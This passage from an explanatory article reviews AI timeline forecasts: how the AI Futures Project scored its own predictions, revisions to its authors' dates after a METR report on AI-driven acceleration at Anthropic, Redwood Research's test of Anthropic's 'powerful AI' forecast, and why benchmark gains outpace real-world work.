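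Verbal predictions leave even more room for judgement, and the team decided that most of them were on pace. It admitted that some had been easy, such as the description of how companies train chatbots, which was already true when the scenario came out. The team also counted the prediction that companies would update their models frequently as broadly right. One reader commented that nobody had defined "frequently" and gave the prediction a B or B−.

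Ray Kurzweil scored his own predictions more than twice as high as volunteers did, so outside graders might also be harsher on the AI Futures Project than it was on itself. The project published all its numerical predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so an outsider could choose different weights and see how much the 65% figure changes. The verbal predictions would need graders who had not seen the team's verdicts, because it is easy to agree with "broadly accurate" after reading it.

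### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The team's own dates have moved in both directions since it began the scenario.

| Stated | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AGI | Kokotajlo's median is about 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | His median is later, but 2027 is close to the team's most likely year |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median is 2029 and Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
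| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors think it likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |

The rows forecast different milestones, so they are not directly comparable. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone. Kokotajlo's forecast moved to an earlier date between August and November, even though the milestone stayed the same.

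Other forecasters also saw less progress in 2025 than they had thought possible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonable arguments that AI might manage eight-hour tasks by August. Instead, progress on METR's tasks had been about 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

In their April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gave several reasons for moving their dates earlier. New models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every 4 months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. So a good part of the revision came from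 his judgement about how hard the target was, and the rest from faster measured progress.

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this a huge weakness of their method. In August they added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 keeps doubling, so a speed-up of 1.5 times grows to 2, then 3, then 5. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, but they felt more confident in those dates.

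A METR report on Anthropic, released on 5 November, changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues much more. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario if METR was right. This is consistent with the earlier finding that progress in 2025 was behind the scenario, because the two figures cover different periods and the newer one concerns a single measure, which had been behind at the end of 2025.

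The estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the bottom of that range the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence to protect its trade secrets. One sceptic complained that the report was missing too much, and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

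Many people who worry about AI moved their forecast dates earlier after the report. They were all reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence. Mowshowitz thought most of them should have changed their forecasts months before, when the companies were already describing the acceleration, but he worried that some were now overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

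### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

Anthropic's forecast for "powerful AI" is unusually early for an AI company and is about to come due. The company gave the date in recommendations it sent to the White House science office in March 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and do anything a person can do through a computer. A company could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

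The company stated the forecast with different degrees of confidence, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compares.

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | "Could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House | "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| Anthropic's own post about the submission | "We expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" |

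Taken literally, the first two statements could never be wrong, because something that could happen may still not happen. Only the third is a forecast that can be wrong, and it credits Amodei with more confidence than he expressed in his essay. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, treated the forecast as a 50% chance by early 2027. In late 2025 it put its own estimate at about 6%.

It also proposed a test. Powerful AI should be able to carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do most of the remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast will have failed.

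Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI arriving by the forecast date at 6%, and guessed that Anthropic's forecast meant 50%. On those figures, a miss would favour Redwood Research's forecast by a factor of only about 1.9 (0.94 ÷ 0.50), while a hit would favour Anthropic's by a factor of about 8 (0.50 ÷ 0.06). A miss should therefore reduce people's trust in Anthropic's dates a little, and a hit should increase it a lot. Both factors would change if Anthropic meant something other than 50%.

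To get evidence before July 2027, Redwood Research worked out which earlier milestones Anthropic should expect. AI would have to make research engineers nearly three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. It would have to do virtually all of their work by December, and virtually all AI research by February 2027. Redwood itself expected engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. Even if the milestones through June 2026 were met, Redwood would have raised its estimate for early 2027 only to about 15%.

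As of early December 2026, the "late 2026" part of the forecast has almost run out. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter critical of Anthropic, quotes the same essay as saying that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future". By Amodei's own account, AI does not yet meet the AI research part of Redwood Research's test. In September he had hoped that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

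Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour safer (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Training of the next model is now due to start in January, so it seems unlikely to be ready in time to fulfil an "early 2027" forecast.

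If the forecast proves wrong, Anthropic could blame the delay. But the 2025 statements included no condition about a slowdown, unlike the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. A fair grader might allow six extra weeks, which would move Redwood Research's test to the middle of August, but should not accept the delay as an explanation if powerful AI still doesn't exist in 2029. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the length of the pause, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule.

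Anthropic's forecast will probably prove too early, but its critics may have been too cautious about 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's central estimate of about 2. If METR is right, Anthropic's engineers have probably sped up by much more than the factor of 1.75 that Redwood Research expected, since a given speedup in engineering produces a smaller speedup in overall AI progress.

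### Test scores and real work

People can underestimate AI's future test scores and still overestimate what it will do at work. This can happen because a test usually has clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, while at work someone first has to find out what the customer wants, and the result has to fit into a system that other people are changing.

In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged that this had not come true on time, though the details were complicated. By then AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their projects, but the staff reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

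A faster programmer also does not speed up everything else. Redwood Research estimates that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. One can get the same figure by supposing that engineering takes up 46% of the time in a research project and that the rest continues as before. The project's speed is then multiplied by

1 ÷ (0.54 + 0.46 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.7

However much faster the engineers became, the work as a whole would go less than twice as fast, because the other 54% would still take as long as it does now. Anyone who extrapolated from the engineers alone would greatly overestimate the overall speedup.

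The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters are making this mistake on a large scale. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in everyday research than METR's tests or AI 2027 would suggest. He also found that the gap was growing. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success rose much more slowly than either METR's tests or AI 2027 had implied.

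Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's November report covered only Anthropic. METR also measured the acceleration by scores on well-specified tests, the kind of evidence Naam distrusts. Both could be right, because AI may be making Anthropic's models improve faster on tests while remaining unreliable at long, messy projects elsewhere.

Forecasters do not always err in these directions. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned, and revenue is surely a real-world effect. Customers may pay for a system that saves them some time long before it can do a whole job, so revenue can grow quickly while automation lags.

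Applying a single discount for optimism to all of insiders' forecasts is therefore a bad idea. Suppose AI first passes a coding test after two years and first does a programmer's whole job after four. An insider who expected both after two years was right about the test but two years too early about the job. Doubling both her forecasts would correct the one for the job but make the one for the test two years too late, which is the same error made by an outsider who expected both after four years.

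The 2022 results give no reason to move AI experts' forecasts of test scores towards those of outsiders. It is reasonable to add some delay to forecasts of effects on work, since Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But it would be risky to apply the same ratio to longer forecasts and turn ten years into thirty. The delay could be a fairly constant number of months, in which case it would hardly affect a forecast of AGI in 2040, though it would matter a great deal for a product due next spring.
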